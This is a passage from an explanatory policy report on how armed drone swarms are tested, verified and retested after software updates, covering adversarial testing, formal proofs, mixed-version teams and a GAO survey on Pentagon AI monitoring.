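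Testing against adaptive adversaries is harder. Engineers can train opponents against the team's frozen policies, but a defence against one attack may not stop the next, as with KataGo. Testers who report that no adversary succeeded should state how much computation the adversaries received and what they could change, because an enemy with more time, or with a jammer that the simulator never included, could still find a weakness.

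To analyse emergent behaviour, reviewers can use clustering to find recurring patterns in recorded flights, and response maps or swapped messages to help explain them. To call a strategy "unanticipated", they would also need a list of expected strategies that the developers wrote before testing.

Formal verification could support narrower claims, such as one about a single decision or about one pair of drones under a simplified model. The memorandum also requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Proofs cannot establish this even in principle, because a proof covers only the conditions in its model. Tests with unfamiliar partners and conditions would have to provide that evidence. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard testing and verification methods within 120 days, by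 3 October, for review before publication where appropriate.

The requirement to reprogram drones quickly can conflict with the need to retest them. Retraining a drone's network may remove a dangerous habit but also change a convention that its partners depend on. Correcting a filter or a simple rule is safer when it solves the problem, because the engineer can see exactly which actions have changed.

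### Updating one network or replacing one drone

Suppose six armed drones have passed their tests, and the manufacturer then changes their software. The table shows how the change would affect each kind of evidence if each drone had its own network and only one network changed, and if all six ran copies of the same network.

| Evidence | One of six separate networks changes | The shared network changes on all six |
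|---|---|---|
| Test flights with the whole team | describe the old team | describe the old team |
| Collision proofs for each of the 15 pairs | 10 still hold | none still hold |
| A team proof based on contracts | holds if the new network keeps its contract | holds if the new network keeps every contract |
| Estimates of neighbours' behaviour or of feasible memories | may be wrong for all six | may be wrong for all six |

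The ten remaining pair proofs would have to hold wherever the other drones are and whatever policies they follow, like the proofs Dong and colleagues use. Contracts preserve more of the evidence, provided the engineer has proved that each network satisfies its contract.

A gradual update creates further combinations. If the six drones are otherwise interchangeable, there are seven possible teams, depending on how many drones have the new software. The manufacturer may have tested only the two in which every drone runs the same version. Testing the five mixed teams to the threshold of one in a thousand would take about 15,000 flights without a failure.

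Retesting only the updated team could miss collisions between updated drones and drones still running the old policy. If retraining reverses the side to which the drones dodge, six updated drones will avoid each other as well as six old ones did, but an updated drone and an old one could crash.

A check for new operating states could miss this too. If the designers gave the drones three modes, such as search, attack and return, the new version may have the same modes and switch between them in the same way, but act differently within a mode. To decide whether the new algorithm "substantially" differs from the approved one, reviewers should therefore compare how both versions behave with the partners they will work with. Measuring how much code changed, or comparing each version's average score when teamed with copies of itself, would not reveal the reversed convention.

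Replacing a partner also raises the question of what counts as the weapon. If the whole swarm is one weapon system, adding another manufacturer's drone changes the system, and the retesting requirement applies. If each drone is a separate system, nobody has changed the software of the remaining five. An engineer could still treat the new drone as a change in the other drones' surroundings, which the owner has to monitor. Just Security points to a similar problem with definitions that focus on a single weapon when future weapons may form a connected network.

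Monitoring after deployment is therefore especially important for mixed teams, but it may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether their project would be monitored continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. The GAO assessed the ten against a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than Directive 3000.09. The office that helps teach staff about the memo's guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.
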